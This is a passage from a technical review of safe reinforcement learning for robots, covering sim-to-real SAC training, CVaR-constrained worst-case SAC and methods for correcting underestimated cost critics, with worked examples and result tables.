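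If SAC works both in simulation and on hardware, a robot can make its worst mistakes in the simulator and then continue training with the same algorithm on the real machine. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 100 training runs on a robot arm, a four-legged robot and a small race car, each starting from a policy trained in simulation. But with common default settings, training on the real machine often made the policy worse.

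They describe a "downward spiral". The critic learned its predictions in the simulator, and on the real robot some of them are too high. The actor shifts towards the overrated actions, which take the robot into states where the predictions are worse still, and the next update does more damage. The remedy follows from a bound on how far a faulty critic can push the actor off course in one update:

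$$\text{error in the actor's update} \;\le\; \beta_\pi \,\lVert C \rVert\, q^M \,\lVert e \rVert$$

Here $e$ is the critic's error, $q$ is the factor (below 1) by which each critic update multiplies that error, $M$ is the number of critic updates between actor updates, $\beta_\pi$ is the actor's step size, and $C$ measures how strongly the actor's gradient depends on the critic. If $q$ is 0.9, one critic update between actor updates leaves 90% of the error, while 20 leave 12%.

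On all three robots, As and colleagues updated the actor once every 20 critic updates and took smaller actor steps, and the policies improved. When they updated the actor with every critic update, none of the policies improved. It also helped to keep data from the simulator or earlier runs, or to fill the replay buffer with real experience before changing the policy. With the full method, the arm picked up a cube almost every time after about ten minutes of training.

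A robot that forgets how to walk will presumably fall, so this stability matters for safety. But As and colleagues measured reward and did not use a cost constraint. People still handled the robots' resets and safety, as they had in 2018.

Other researchers have made the robot tougher. The Open Ant is a 1.2 kg machine with four legs and oversized motors, and its joints can't move far enough for the legs to hit each other. In five trials of 80 minutes each, it learned to walk from scratch using SAC without any safety term, and Lupu and colleagues stepped in mainly to untangle its cables. They also cut the initial phase of random movement from 5,000 steps to 2,000, about four minutes, to reduce the risk of damage. One leg broke during the learning experiments on the robot, and the repair took ten minutes. Building a tougher robot is sensible for research hardware that costs about $2,200, but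 it is a poor solution for a heavy machine that works near people.

Bohlinger and colleagues counted falls on a physical robot, which the Minitaur study did not. Their robot, the 12 kg four-legged HoneyBadger, learned to walk from scratch in an office. They compared SAC with CrossQ, a variant that normalises the data inside the critic and learns quickly with only one update per step. They also tested CrossQ both setting the joint angles directly and adjusting a built-in trotting rhythm.

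| Method (office, walking forward) | Falls in training | Top speed afterwards | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, joint angles | 43 | 0.013 m/s | 40 min |
| CrossQ, joint angles | 15 | 0.85 m/s | 25 min |
| CrossQ, trotting rhythm | 38 | 0.3 m/s | 30 min |

CrossQ with joint angles learned a far better gait than SAC and fell about a third as often, as one would expect if faster learning reduces total violations. The comparison isn't clean, because SAC needed 20 updates per step and could control the robot only 20 times a second, half the rate of CrossQ, and the two used different filters to smooth their movements. Bohlinger and colleagues also report only one count of falls for each setting. Both methods used fixed penalties for tilting, twisting and high motor torque instead of a Lagrange multiplier.

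A robot may also fall rarely because it has learned very little. When Bohlinger and colleagues trained a robot to walk in any direction outdoors, the version with joint angles fell only 6 times, because it stood still instead of walking. The version with the trotting rhythm fell 43 times but learned to move forwards and sideways.

The trotting rhythm also shows that simulated fall counts can be misleading. In simulation, the robot never fell while training with this rhythm, which appeared to be the safer of the two ways to move the legs. In the office, the real robot fell 38 times with it, more than twice as often as with the other rhythm. Many of these falls happened because trotting repeatedly triggered the safety stops that protect the joints. The Minitaur's 40 falls with the constraint and 100 without it also come from a simulator, and the real numbers could differ just as much.

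## Worst-case soft actor-critic: constraining the costliest outcomes

SAC-Lagrangian limits average cost but not how much cost varies between episodes. Suppose two policies both average 15 unsafe steps per episode against a budget of 25, with standard deviations of 3 and 8. If both costs are normally distributed, the first policy exceeds the budget in fewer than one episode in a thousand, and the second in about one in ten. Both policies meet the constraint by the same margin, so the learner keeps whichever earns more reward.

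*WCSAC* (Yang, Simão et al., 2021) gives a more extreme case. Each episode has two steps, and at each step a robot can either move, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or stay put, for no reward and no cost. The cost budget is 1.95 per episode. A policy that moves with probability 0.9 at each step has an average cost of 1.8, which is within the budget, but it moves twice in 81% of episodes, exceeding the budget with a cost of 2.

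Their algorithm, worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC), replaces the average with the *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR. This is the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,C \mid C \ge F_C^{-1}(1-\alpha)\,\bigr]$$

Here $F_C^{-1}(1-\alpha)$ is the cost that only a fraction α of outcomes exceed. Over 100 episodes, CVaR at α = 0.1 is the average cost of the ten costliest, and at α = 1 it is the average of all 100. Despite the name "worst-case", the worst episode can have a far higher cost than the CVaR.

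### A bell curve for future cost

The 2021 version assumes that the future cost of an action follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution). The cost critic then needs only a mean $Q_C$ and a variance $V_C$, and CVaR has a simple formula:

$$\Gamma(s,a,\alpha) = Q_C(s,a) + \frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\sqrt{V_C(s,a)}$$

φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it up to a given point. At α = 0.5, $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$ is 0, where the curve has a height of 0.399, so the formula adds 0.399/0.5 = 0.80 standard deviations to the mean. At α = 0.1, it adds 0.1755/0.1 = 1.755. The two policies above then have the following values:

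| Mean cost | Standard deviation | CVaR at α = 0.5 | CVaR at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| 15 | 8 | 21.4 | 29.0 |

Only the last value exceeds the budget of 25, so a learner with the more variable policy would lower its multiplier at α = 0.5 and raise it at α = 0.1, even though the policy, data and budget are the same in both cases.

The rest of the algorithm is SAC-Lagrangian with Γ in place of the predicted mean cost, both in the actor loss and in the multiplier update. The α in Γ is the risk level, not SAC's temperature. The actor loss now penalizes unpredictable costs as well as high expected costs. For example, an action with a mean cost of 17 and a standard deviation of 2 has a higher mean than one with a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 8, but at α = 0.1 its Γ is much lower, 20.5 compared with 29.0.

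These examples ignore discounting. The real critics discount later costs, so Yang and colleagues scale the budget down to match.

WCSAC adjusts the multiplier using Γ averaged over states from the replay buffer. Γ accounts for chance events that follow a given state, but averaging it can hide states with high risk. Suppose half of all layouts are easy and always cost 0, while the other half are crowded and always cost 40. Once the robot can tell which layout it is in, its future cost has no variance, so Γ equals the mean cost, which is 0 in easy layouts and 40 in crowded ones. The average is 20, which meets a budget of 25 even though half of all episodes cost 40.

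### Learning the variance

The mean critic learns in the same way as an ordinary cost critic. The variance needs a separate rule, because a single transition has only one outcome. If $C'$ is the cost from the next state onwards, then $C = c + \gamma C'$. Squaring this, taking the expectation and subtracting the square of the mean gives the update that WCSAC uses:

$$V_C(s,a) = c^2 - Q_C(s,a)^2 + 2\gamma c\,\mathbb{E}[Q_C(s',a')] + \gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[V_C(s',a') + Q_C(s',a')^2\bigr]$$

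When the mean critic is accurate, most of this cancels:

$$V_C(s,a) = \gamma^2\bigl(\mathbb{E}[V_C(s',a')] + \text{Var}[Q_C(s',a')]\bigr)$$

The variance of future cost at the current step is the average variance that remains after the next step, plus the variance of the mean costs across the situations the robot might reach. Suppose a robot has a 90% chance of reaching open floor, where future cost has a mean of 5 and a variance of 10, and a 10% chance of slipping into a crowded corner, where the mean is 35 and the variance is 50. Without discounting, the average remaining variance is 14, and the difference between the two means adds 81. The total variance is 95, which gives a standard deviation of about 9.7. Most of that variance comes from the chance of slipping.

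Separate networks learn the mean and variance of the cumulative cost. The variance network minimises the squared difference between the predicted and target standard deviations. The variance target contains $-Q_C(s,a)^2$, where $Q_C$ is the mean network's prediction, so an error in the predicted mean also distorts the variance estimate.

### Costs that do not follow a bell curve

Rare accidents skew the cost distribution, so a Gaussian fits it badly. If nine episodes in ten cost 4 and the tenth costs 34, the mean is 7 and the standard deviation is 9. For α = 0.1, the Gaussian formula gives a CVaR of 22.8, which is within a budget of 25, but the worst tenth of episodes cost 34. At α = 0.5, the formula overestimates CVaR, giving 14.2 when the true value is 10.

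Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022) demonstrate the problem in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, using a toy game in which a spy's missions leave traces that count as cost. When every spy completes 100 missions, the total cost is close to a bell curve and the Gaussian critic keeps CVaR within budget. In a second version, spies who have learned too little after five missions retire early, which gives the total cost two peaks. The Gaussian critic still meets the constraint for α between 0.7 and 1, but violations grow as α falls below 0.7.

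They replace the bell curve with an *implicit quantile network*. It takes a fraction τ as an extra input and outputs $C_\tau(s,a)$, the cost that a fraction τ of outcomes stay below. The learner draws two fractions at random and computes the error

$$\delta = c + \gamma\,C_{\tau'}(s',a') - C_\tau(s,a)$$

It weights this error by τ when the prediction is too low and by 1 − τ when it is too high. At τ = 0.9, an underestimate counts nine times as much as an overestimate of the same size, which pushes the prediction up to the 90th percentile. To estimate CVaR, the learner averages the network's outputs for values of τ between 1 − α and 1. In the example above, every quantile beyond 0.9 is 34, so a well-trained network gives the correct answer. In the spy game, this critic met the constraint at every α, though it was more cautious than necessary at low values of α.

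Quantile estimates still get less reliable for rarer outcomes. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026) prove in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* that the error in CVaR is at most the root-mean-square error of the quantiles divided by √α. The bound is 1.4 times that error at α = 0.5, 3.2 times at 0.1 and 10 times at 0.01.

### Safety Gym results after training

In the 2021 experiments, a simulated Point robot learned to reach a fixed goal without driving through a fixed hazard, at a cost of 1 per step inside it. Each method trained for 3 million steps with three random seeds and a budget of 15. Yang and colleagues then ran 300 test episodes per method:

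| Method | Mean cost | Worst half | Worst tenth | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no constraint | 21.7 | 42.8 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 14.3 | 28.6 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.9 | 4.2 | 8.4 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.1 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

SAC-Lagrangian met its budget on average, but the worst tenth of its episodes accounted for 99% of its total cost and had more than twice the cost of the worst tenth under unconstrained SAC. Each version of WCSAC met the constraint at its own risk level, but only the version with α = 0.1 kept the cost of its worst tenth under 15.

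WCSAC with α = 0.1 reduced both the mean cost and the tail cost to about a tenth of SAC-Lagrangian's values, though nearly all the remaining cost fell in one episode out of ten. The test pools episodes from three trained policies, so the worst 30 could come mostly from one unlucky training run.

The 2022 experiments used ten seeds and harder tasks. In PointGoal1 the robot drives to a goal among several hazards, and in CarButton1 a car must press the right button while avoiding hazards and moving obstacles. Training took 4.5 million steps, with a budget of 25. "Worst half" is CVaR at α = 0.5:

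| Method | PointGoal1 return | Mean cost | Worst half | CarButton1 return | Mean cost | Worst half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no constraint | 28.9 | 62.8 | 71.6 | 21.4 | 201.1 | 247.1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 17.8 | 24.5 | 30.1 | 0.5 | 26.2 | 35.1 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 23.1 | 40.4 | 61.2 | 11.5 | 65.0 | 80.9 |
| Gaussian WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 19.5 | 37.2 | 38.3 | 7.1 | 58.5 | 63.0 |
| Quantile WCSAC, α = 1 | 15.5 | 23.4 | 28.7 | 1.4 | 24.0 | 32.3 |
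| Quantile WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 9.2 | 20.8 | 22.6 | 0.6 | 16.0 | 20.1 |

The Gaussian version failed on both tasks. The shape of the cost distribution's tail can't fully explain this, because even the mean cost was over budget. Yang and colleagues found that the multiplier quickly settled at a small value. The critic's estimates were apparently below the budget while the real costs were well above it, so the algorithm put little weight on safety.

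The quantile critic brought mean cost within budget even at α = 1, where CVaR is just the mean, so that improvement must come from better cost estimates and not from caution about the tail. Lowering α to 0.5 also brought the average cost of the worst half of outcomes within budget. Returns were much lower, however, especially on CarButton1, where the safest policy earned 3% of the return of unconstrained SAC.

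### Which tails a learner can control

A tighter budget on average cost might have the same effect as a constraint on the tail. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, tested this idea and several others in Safety-Gymnasium, with training runs of up to 1 million steps. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes and compared the average cost of the ten worst episodes to a budget of 25.

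On three navigation tasks, five standard algorithms had costs between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget in the worst tenth of outcomes. Constrained policy optimization, an on-policy method that restricts each policy update to respect the budget, had a mean cost of 19 on PointGoal1, which was within budget, but a cost of 139 in the worst tenth. SAC-Lagrangian exceeded the budget on both measures, with a mean of 48 and a worst-tenth cost of 116.

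Tetteh and Fleming then tried four stronger kinds of constraint on PointGoal1, including a quantile cost critic. Another was similar to the method in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023), which adds the cost accumulated so far to the robot's state and penalises its reward once that cost exceeds the budget. This method uses a running total instead of a forecast. All four failed in the same way. As the penalties grew, the return fell towards zero, while the cost of the worst tenth stayed above about 130.

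The results were much better on four locomotion tasks. In these, a simulated body runs under a speed limit, and each step above the limit adds a cost of 1. An algorithm with several quantile critics and a fixed λ kept the worst tenth of episodes within budget on every seed in three of the four tasks. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail of the cost distribution can be controlled when the policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and successful. All 200 test episodes of one policy on a running task were within budget, with high returns, whereas only 7% of episodes on a button-pressing task were both safe and successful.

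This makes sense, because a running robot can obey a speed limit by slowing down a little, whereas the way to a goal may lead through hazards. But the locomotion tasks penalize speeding rather than falling, so the good results may not carry over to a robot like the Minitaur.

On two of the running tasks, the tail measure was unnecessary, since every seed still kept its worst tenth within budget when Tetteh and Fleming penalised the mean predicted cost instead of CVaR. SAC-Lagrangian also achieved this when they lowered its training budget from 25 to 10 or 5, though they tested only one seed per task. On HalfCheetah, its return was then 1,693, compared with 2,868 for the algorithm with quantile critics. Their comparison with WCSAC is less informative because they used the Gaussian version and fixed λ at 5, whereas WCSAC normally adjusts it.

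Navigation results look less discouraging when the tail is defined as the worst half of episodes instead of the worst tenth. In the 2022 experiments, quantile WCSAC kept the worst half of its PointGoal1 episodes within budget. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with an improved WCSAC on a version of the task with 400-step episodes and a budget of 10. After 5 million steps, the worst half of episodes had an average cost of 8.7. Both groups trained for several times as long as Tetteh and Fleming, and neither reported results for the worst tenth, so it is unclear whether the longer training or the milder definition matters more.

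### Cost during training

These figures all describe trained policies. There is less evidence on violations during training, and none of it comes from a physical robot. In 2021, Yang and colleagues plotted the violation rate and found that WCSAC caused fewer violations during training at lower values of α, but they gave no totals. Keswani and colleagues found that lower values also reduced the average training cost. This is expected because CVaR is never lower than the mean, so a smaller α works like a tighter budget.

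A lower rate can still leave many violations. At its final rate of unsafe steps, the safest policy on PointGoal1 would have taken about 94,000 of them over 4.5 million training steps, and the real total was probably higher. On the simpler fixed-hazard task, Yang and colleagues saw robots drive into the hazard early in training and get stuck there. They acknowledge that they "cannot ensure a safe training process".

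The main problem is that CVaR accounts for randomness in the outcomes but not for the critic's lack of data. A robot on a slippery floor may fall or stay upright by chance, and a well-trained critic can learn the odds, but early in training it hasn't learned them yet. Suppose it predicts a mean cost of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 for crossing a ledge that the robot has never tried. CVaR at α = 0.1 is then 3.8, however dangerous the ledge may be. The variance update doesn't increase this estimate when data are scarce, and a single lucky crossing may move both the mean and the variance towards zero.

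Safe Langevin SAC, by Keswani and colleagues, partly addresses this problem by setting the multiplier from real episodes instead of the critic's prediction. It uses the plain multiplier update but replaces the average of recent episode costs with their CVaR. Suppose the critic predicts a CVaR of 12, but the two highest costs in the last ten episodes are 90 and 60. With α = 0.2 and a budget of 25, WCSAC would lower λ, while Safe Langevin SAC would raise it because the CVaR of the recent costs is 75, the average of those two. This should prevent the Gaussian critic's failure on PointGoal1, where λ stayed small while real costs were over budget.

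However, the multiplier can respond only after the costly episodes have happened. The actor also uses the critic's estimates to choose between actions, so a higher λ doesn't help much if the critic wrongly gives a safe action and a dangerous one the same cost. Safe Langevin SAC trains several reward critics and adds random noise to their updates to keep them different, but it has only one cost critic because the noise made the cost estimates unstable.

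Keswani and colleagues compared six algorithms on ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five seeds each. Safe Langevin SAC had the lowest mean cost on seven tasks, tying with WCSAC at zero on one of them. WCSAC had a lower cost on PointGoal1 (3.2 against 16.9) but only half the return. The comparison covers only mean costs, so it doesn't show whether the tail of the cost distribution improved. In a driving simulator, none of the algorithms met the limit of 0.1 collisions or departures from the road per episode.

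Several cost critics can reveal ignorance by disagreeing. If they start from different random weights, their predictions tend to agree where data are plentiful and differ where they are scarce. McCarthy and colleagues use this in ORAC, or optimistic risk-averse actor-critic, which extends WCSAC and which Tetteh and Fleming adapted for their own algorithm. While it gathers data, ORAC shifts each action in the direction that increases

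$$\bigl(\bar{Q}_R + \beta_R \sigma_R\bigr) - \bar\lambda\,\bigl(\bar{Q}_{C,\alpha} - \beta_C \sigma_C\bigr)$$

The bars over $Q$ mark averages over the critics, and each σ is the spread between them. The weight $\bar\lambda$ is the learned multiplier, reduced when the optimistic cost estimate is below the budget and increased when it is above. If five critics predict an average CVaR of 30 with a spread of 8, and $\beta_C$ is 1, ORAC explores as though the cost were 22, so disagreement about an action's cost makes that action more attractive.

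The reason for this optimism is that a cautious learner may never find the safe solution. In McCarthy and colleagues' test maze, a short route to the goal has a cost of 2, or 20 if a guard is present, and a longer route always has a cost of 4. With a 15% chance of a guard, the short route's average cost is 4.7, which is within the budget of 5 and so satisfies SAC-Lagrangian's constraint. Its CVaR at α = 0.05 is 20, so only the long route is acceptable under a CVaR constraint. WCSAC found the long route in 60% of runs and took neither route to the goal in the rest, while ORAC found the long route in every run. When the chance of a guard fell to 10%, WCSAC succeeded in 30% of runs and ORAC in 80%.

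ORAC also needed fewer steps, 230,000 on average against 308,000 in the first setting, counting each failed run as 500,000. Faster learning could reduce total violations, but on a physical robot the extra exploration would happen where the critics' cost estimates are most uncertain. McCarthy and colleagues say that ORAC does not guarantee safe exploration, and they propose a future version that switches between optimism and caution during training. To protect the hardware, a learner could add the critics' disagreement to the cost estimate instead of subtracting it, which would give 38 in the example above. LAMBDA applies similar pessimism to its world model's predictions.

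## Correcting cost estimates learned from replayed data

SAC-Lagrangian and WCSAC use a cost critic's estimates both to choose the robot's actions and to adjust the multiplier according to whether the robot is over budget. If the estimates are too low, the robot takes more dangerous actions and the penalty for danger falls. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, looked for this error in SAC-Lagrangian. At intervals during training, they ran the current policy for 100 episodes and compared its real discounted cost with the critic's prediction. On both of their example tasks, the critic severely underestimated the cost, and the policy often exceeded its budget.

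Cost estimates learned from replayed data can be wrong for two reasons. An actor trained to choose low-cost actions tends to choose those whose cost the critic has underestimated. The replay buffer also holds states that earlier policies visited, so an average over the buffer may not describe what the robot does now.

### How an unbiased critic produces an underestimate

Suppose a robot can cross a room by five routes. Each has a true cost of 30 unsafe steps and earns the same reward, and the budget is 25. The critic's errors average zero:

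| Route | True cost | Critic's error | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | −8 | 22 |
| B | 30 | −3 | 27 |
| C | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| D | 30 | +4 | 34 |
| E | 30 | +7 | 37 |

The actor picks route A because it looks cheapest. Its estimated cost meets the budget, and its true cost exceeds the budget by 5. With a step size of 0.02, λ falls by 0.06 when it should have risen by 0.10. The critic has no overall bias here. The bias comes from choosing the minimum, and it holds for any zero-mean error ε:

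$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\min_a\,(Q_C(s,a) + \varepsilon_a)\bigr] \;\le\; \min_a Q_C(s,a)$$

The error then spreads because the critic learns partly from its own predictions. The low estimate for route A becomes part of the target for the state before it, where the actor again picks the action with the lowest estimate. If each step of this process lowers the target by 0.05 and γ is 0.99, the underestimate can grow to 0.05/(1 − 0.99) = 5 unsafe steps.

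If the robot takes route A, it will record the real cost, and the critic's estimate will rise. But on hardware, that correction requires at least one bad crossing, and the same thing can then happen on the next route with a low estimated cost.

Reward critics overestimate instead, which does less harm. If a reward critic overestimates the value of every action by 8, the ranking of actions stays the same and so does the policy. A cost critic that underestimates the cost of every action by 8 also keeps the ranking, but the multiplier update compares that estimate with a fixed budget, so the multiplier can fall when it should rise. Wu and colleagues make this argument, and *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) repeats it for offline learning, in which the learner has only a fixed dataset.

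The bias can also arise without replay. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, found consistent underestimation in constrained policy optimization and the PID Lagrangian, which normally learn from fresh data. They computed the true costs from 1,000 episodes of each policy. According to Wu and colleagues, replay makes the errors larger because the critic has to estimate the cost of the current policy's actions from data that other policies gathered. If every error in the table were twice as large, route A's estimated cost would be 14.

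### Conservative augmented Lagrangian

Wu and colleagues propose a method called conservative augmented Lagrangian, or CAL. It extends SAC and trains several cost critics on the same stored data, four for the locomotion tasks and six for Safety Gym. The critics differ only in their random starting weights. Instead of a single estimate, CAL uses an *upper confidence bound*, which is the critics' average plus a multiple $k$ of their standard deviation:

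$$Q_C^{\text{UCB}}(s,a) = \bar{Q}_C(s,a) + k\,\sigma_C(s,a)$$

CAL adds this kind of spread to the cost in both the actor loss and the multiplier update, whereas ORAC, McCarthy and colleagues' exploration method, subtracts it while gathering data.

Suppose four critics estimate the cost of route A at 12, 18, 26 and 32. The average is 22 and the standard deviation is 7.6. With $k$ = 0.5, the value CAL uses on all but one task, the bound is 25.8. This is still well below the true cost of 30, but it is over the budget, so λ now rises, as it should. With $k$ = 2, the bound is 37.2. If the critics' average for route B is 27 with a standard deviation of 1, its bound at the same $k$ is 29, so the actor switches to route B, whose cost is better known.

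The bound helps only where the critics disagree. Because they all learn from the same data, they can make the same mistake, especially when violations are rare. On PointButton2, a Safety Gym task with sparse costs, Wu and colleagues found that the bound did not overestimate the cost early in training. Critics that have seen hardly any violations may all predict a cost close to zero, and the bound then stays low even though their estimates are unreliable.

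CAL's other component is the augmented Lagrangian, whose quadratic penalty makes the weight on cost respond immediately to the amount by which the upper bound exceeds the budget. Wu and colleagues use it partly to undo some of the caution that the bound introduces. The penalty steadies the policy, which then gathers data from a narrower range of behaviour, so the critics learn that range better and their estimates differ less. The bound then falls towards the true cost, and the policy can use more of its real budget. They prove that with a large enough quadratic penalty, a combined measure of how fast the policy and λ are changing falls steadily near a locally optimal policy. The proof doesn't cover the early phase, when the policy is far from any optimum and a physical robot is probably in most danger.

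### What CAL achieved in simulation

Wu and colleagues tested CAL with six random seeds on Safety Gym tasks and on simulated bodies with a speed constraint. CAL outperformed three off-policy baselines when data were scarce: SAC with a PID multiplier, WCSAC with α = 0.1, and constrained variational policy optimization, which separates the policy update from the multiplier update. The on-policy baselines ran for 5 million steps each. CAL reached about the same reward as the best of them in far fewer steps, although one on-policy method earned more reward on several Safety Gym tasks. No on-policy baseline met the constraint on every task.

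To show violations during training, Wu and colleagues divide each run into quarters and plot the distribution of episode costs in each. CAL exceeded the budget less often than the other methods during training, and its episode costs became steadier and moved closer to the budget as training went on. The study does not report the total violations in any run, so a robot's owner has no count to compare with the cost of repairs.

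Much of CAL's speed comes from making more updates per real step. It makes 20 on most tasks, 10 on Humanoid and 40 on HalfCheetah, while most of the baselines ran at lower default settings. Wu and colleagues also tried the baselines with 1, 10 and 20 updates per step. More updates improved the baselines' rewards but not their ability to stay within budget. This fits the account of the bias, since extra updates on the same data give the actor more chances to exploit the critic's mistakes. It suggests that the correction makes such heavy reuse of data safe enough to be useful.

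Several further experiments changed one setting at a time:

| Setting | When larger | When zero |
|---|---|---|
| $k$, weight on the critics' disagreement | lower cost in training and testing; too large a value reduces reward | many more violations; no policy within budget on PointButton2 or CarButton1 |
| $c$, strength of the quadratic penalty | less oscillation, slower growth in reward | severe oscillation |
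| Number of cost critics | generally lower cost, with the clearest benefit on the harder CarButton2 | not applicable |

The failure at $k$ = 0 is the best evidence that the upper bound matters, because everything else in the algorithm stayed the same.

CAL's one real-world test was in online advertising. Each method bid for advertising slots on a live platform, using a policy that changed only once a week, and had to meet a minimum return for each advertiser. In the fourth week, CAL broke this constraint in 17.3% of cases, compared with 19.5% to 23.1% for the other methods, and brought in more than twice the payments of the next best method. A robot that collects data all day and trains overnight would follow a similar schedule, but bidding doesn't involve falls or collisions, and a 17% violation rate would be poor for a robot.

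### Other ways to raise the estimate

*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) builds on CAL but replaces its critics with quantile critics, which predict a range of possible costs. Its algorithm, COX-Q, pools the predictions of several critics, sorts them and discards the lowest. If the pooled values are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, dropping the lowest raises the average from 30 to 35.

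COX-Q also restricts exploration, which CAL does not do directly. Like ORAC, it shifts the robot's actions in a direction that looks promising, but it limits the size of the shift. If the predicted cost is 20, the budget is 25, and a shift of one unit would add 10, the robot may shift its action by at most half a unit. If the predicted cost is already over budget, the robot may not make any shift that would raise it further. These limits depend on the critic's predictions, so the algorithm also reduces the maximum shift everywhere when the average measured cost in the most recent part of the buffer is too high. Li and colleagues report that this kept costs under control during data collection in simulation, but they acknowledge that it does not work reliably early in training, when the critics lack data.

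Gao and colleagues' method, MICE, raises the cost estimate only near states known to be unsafe. It stores unsafe states that the previous policy visited and adds an extra cost to any state that resembles them. The critic then overestimates the cost near those states, which discourages the robot from returning to them. MICE uses fresh data, but Li and colleagues think its memory could in principle be added to an off-policy learner. The memory only helps in places where the robot has already violated the constraint. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025), which addresses offline learning, raises the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions as well as unsafe ones.

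### When the buffer no longer matches the robot

CAL and SAC-Lagrangian both update λ using a cost estimate averaged over the replay buffer, as does the off-policy Lagrangian method in *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a toolkit for autonomous driving. The actions in this average come from the current policy, but the states come from all the policies that filled the buffer, so better critics do not solve the problem of old states.

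Suppose half of the stored states come from an early policy that stayed on open floor, where the future cost is 10. The other half come from the latest policy, which has learned to drive between obstacles, where the future cost is 35. The average is 22.5, so λ falls even though the robot now has a cost of 35 per episode. This would happen even with a perfect critic. After a bad start, a buffer full of dangerous states can also keep λ high long after the robot has stopped going near them, so the robot wastes steps being overly careful.

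The direct solution is to set λ from the cost of recent real episodes, as PPO-Lagrangian and Safe Langevin SAC do. Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, defend this choice for a learner that trains inside a world model. They point out that λ then follows the real constraint, and that underestimating all predicted costs by the same factor has no effect in their algorithm. However, in one of their simulated control tasks with a tight limit, λ rose too slowly to meet the limit, and a step size ten times larger met it but reduced the reward.

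In *SGPC*, Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026) instead use real costs to adjust the critic. They compare its average prediction over a batch from the buffer with the average cost of the latest real episodes, then shift every prediction by the difference. If the critic predicts 22 on average and the real figure is 30, every prediction rises by 8. In the room example, route A would then have an estimated cost of 30 and no longer appear to meet the budget. It would still have the lowest estimate of the five routes, since adding a constant does not change the ranking. Liu and colleagues call the shift a heuristic because the two averages cover different states.

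Their algorithm uses the shifted estimates to guide the actor. For each stored state, it tries small random changes to the action, picks one that lowers the predicted excess cost without moving far, and trains the actor towards it. A second multiplier controls the strength of this pull and never decreases, so the pull returns at full strength if the policy exceeds the cost limit again. The ordinary λ still uses the unshifted critic's estimate for the suggested safer action, rather than for the action the robot takes. Searching for a lower-cost action among noisy estimates can also introduce the selection error that it is meant to reduce.

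Even so, adding this guidance to SAC-Lagrangian on PointGoal1, with a budget of 25, reduced the average cost in test episodes from 21.3 to 12.6 and increased the return from 20.6 to 25.6. Plain SAC-Lagrangian already met the budget on average here, but on a task of the same name it had a cost of 40 in the 2022 experiments by Yang and colleagues and 48 in those of Tetteh and Fleming. The length of training and other details differed, so the size of the bias seems to depend heavily on how researchers set up the algorithm.

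### Off-policy trust-region CVaR

Kim and Oh (2022), in *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk*, correct for old data before deciding whether a policy meets its budget. Their method, off-policy TRC, starts from the measured cost of the current policy π and uses the buffer only to estimate how much the cost would change under a new policy π′:

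$$J_C^{\mu,\pi}(\pi') = J_C(\pi) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim\mu}\left[\frac{\pi'(a|s)}{\mu(a|s)}\,A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\right]$$

Here μ represents the earlier policies that filled the buffer, and $A_C^{\pi}$ is how much more an action costs than the current policy's average. The ratio corrects for how often the earlier policies chose each action. Kim and Oh call this expression a *surrogate function* because it stands in for a cost they could otherwise measure only by running the new policy.

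A task with one decision per episode shows the effect (γ is then 0 and the factor in front is 1). A shortcut costs 40 and a detour costs 10. The old policies took the shortcut 20% of the time and the current policy takes it 50% of the time, so the current policy's average cost is 25, exactly on budget. The plain average of the stored costs is 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 10 = 16, which wrongly suggests plenty of room. Now consider a new policy that would take the shortcut 60% of the time. Relative to the current average, the shortcut costs 15 more and the detour 15 less. The estimated change is

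$$0.2 \times \frac{0.6}{0.2} \times 15 \;-\; 0.8 \times \frac{0.4}{0.8} \times 15 = 3$$

This gives a cost of 28, which is correct and over budget.

A second surrogate does the same for the squared cost. Together, the two surrogates give a mean and a variance, which the bell-curve formula from the first version of WCSAC converts into a CVaR. Off-policy TRC therefore has the same weakness as that version when costs do not follow a bell curve.

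The correction works less well over many steps because it adjusts for the new policy's different actions but not for the different states those actions lead to. The ratios can also become extreme. If the old policies took the shortcut only 1% of the time, each stored example would count sixty times. *GIPO* (2026) describes the same problem in reinforcement learning generally, where a growing lag between old and current policies makes a few ratios very large.

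Kim and Oh limit both errors with a *trust region*, a cap on how far one update can move the policy. They prove that the true CVaR exceeds the estimate by at most a constant times the product of two distances, from the old policies to the new one and from the current policy to the new one. They measure the size of an update by the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and make the cap shrink as the buffer gets out of date:

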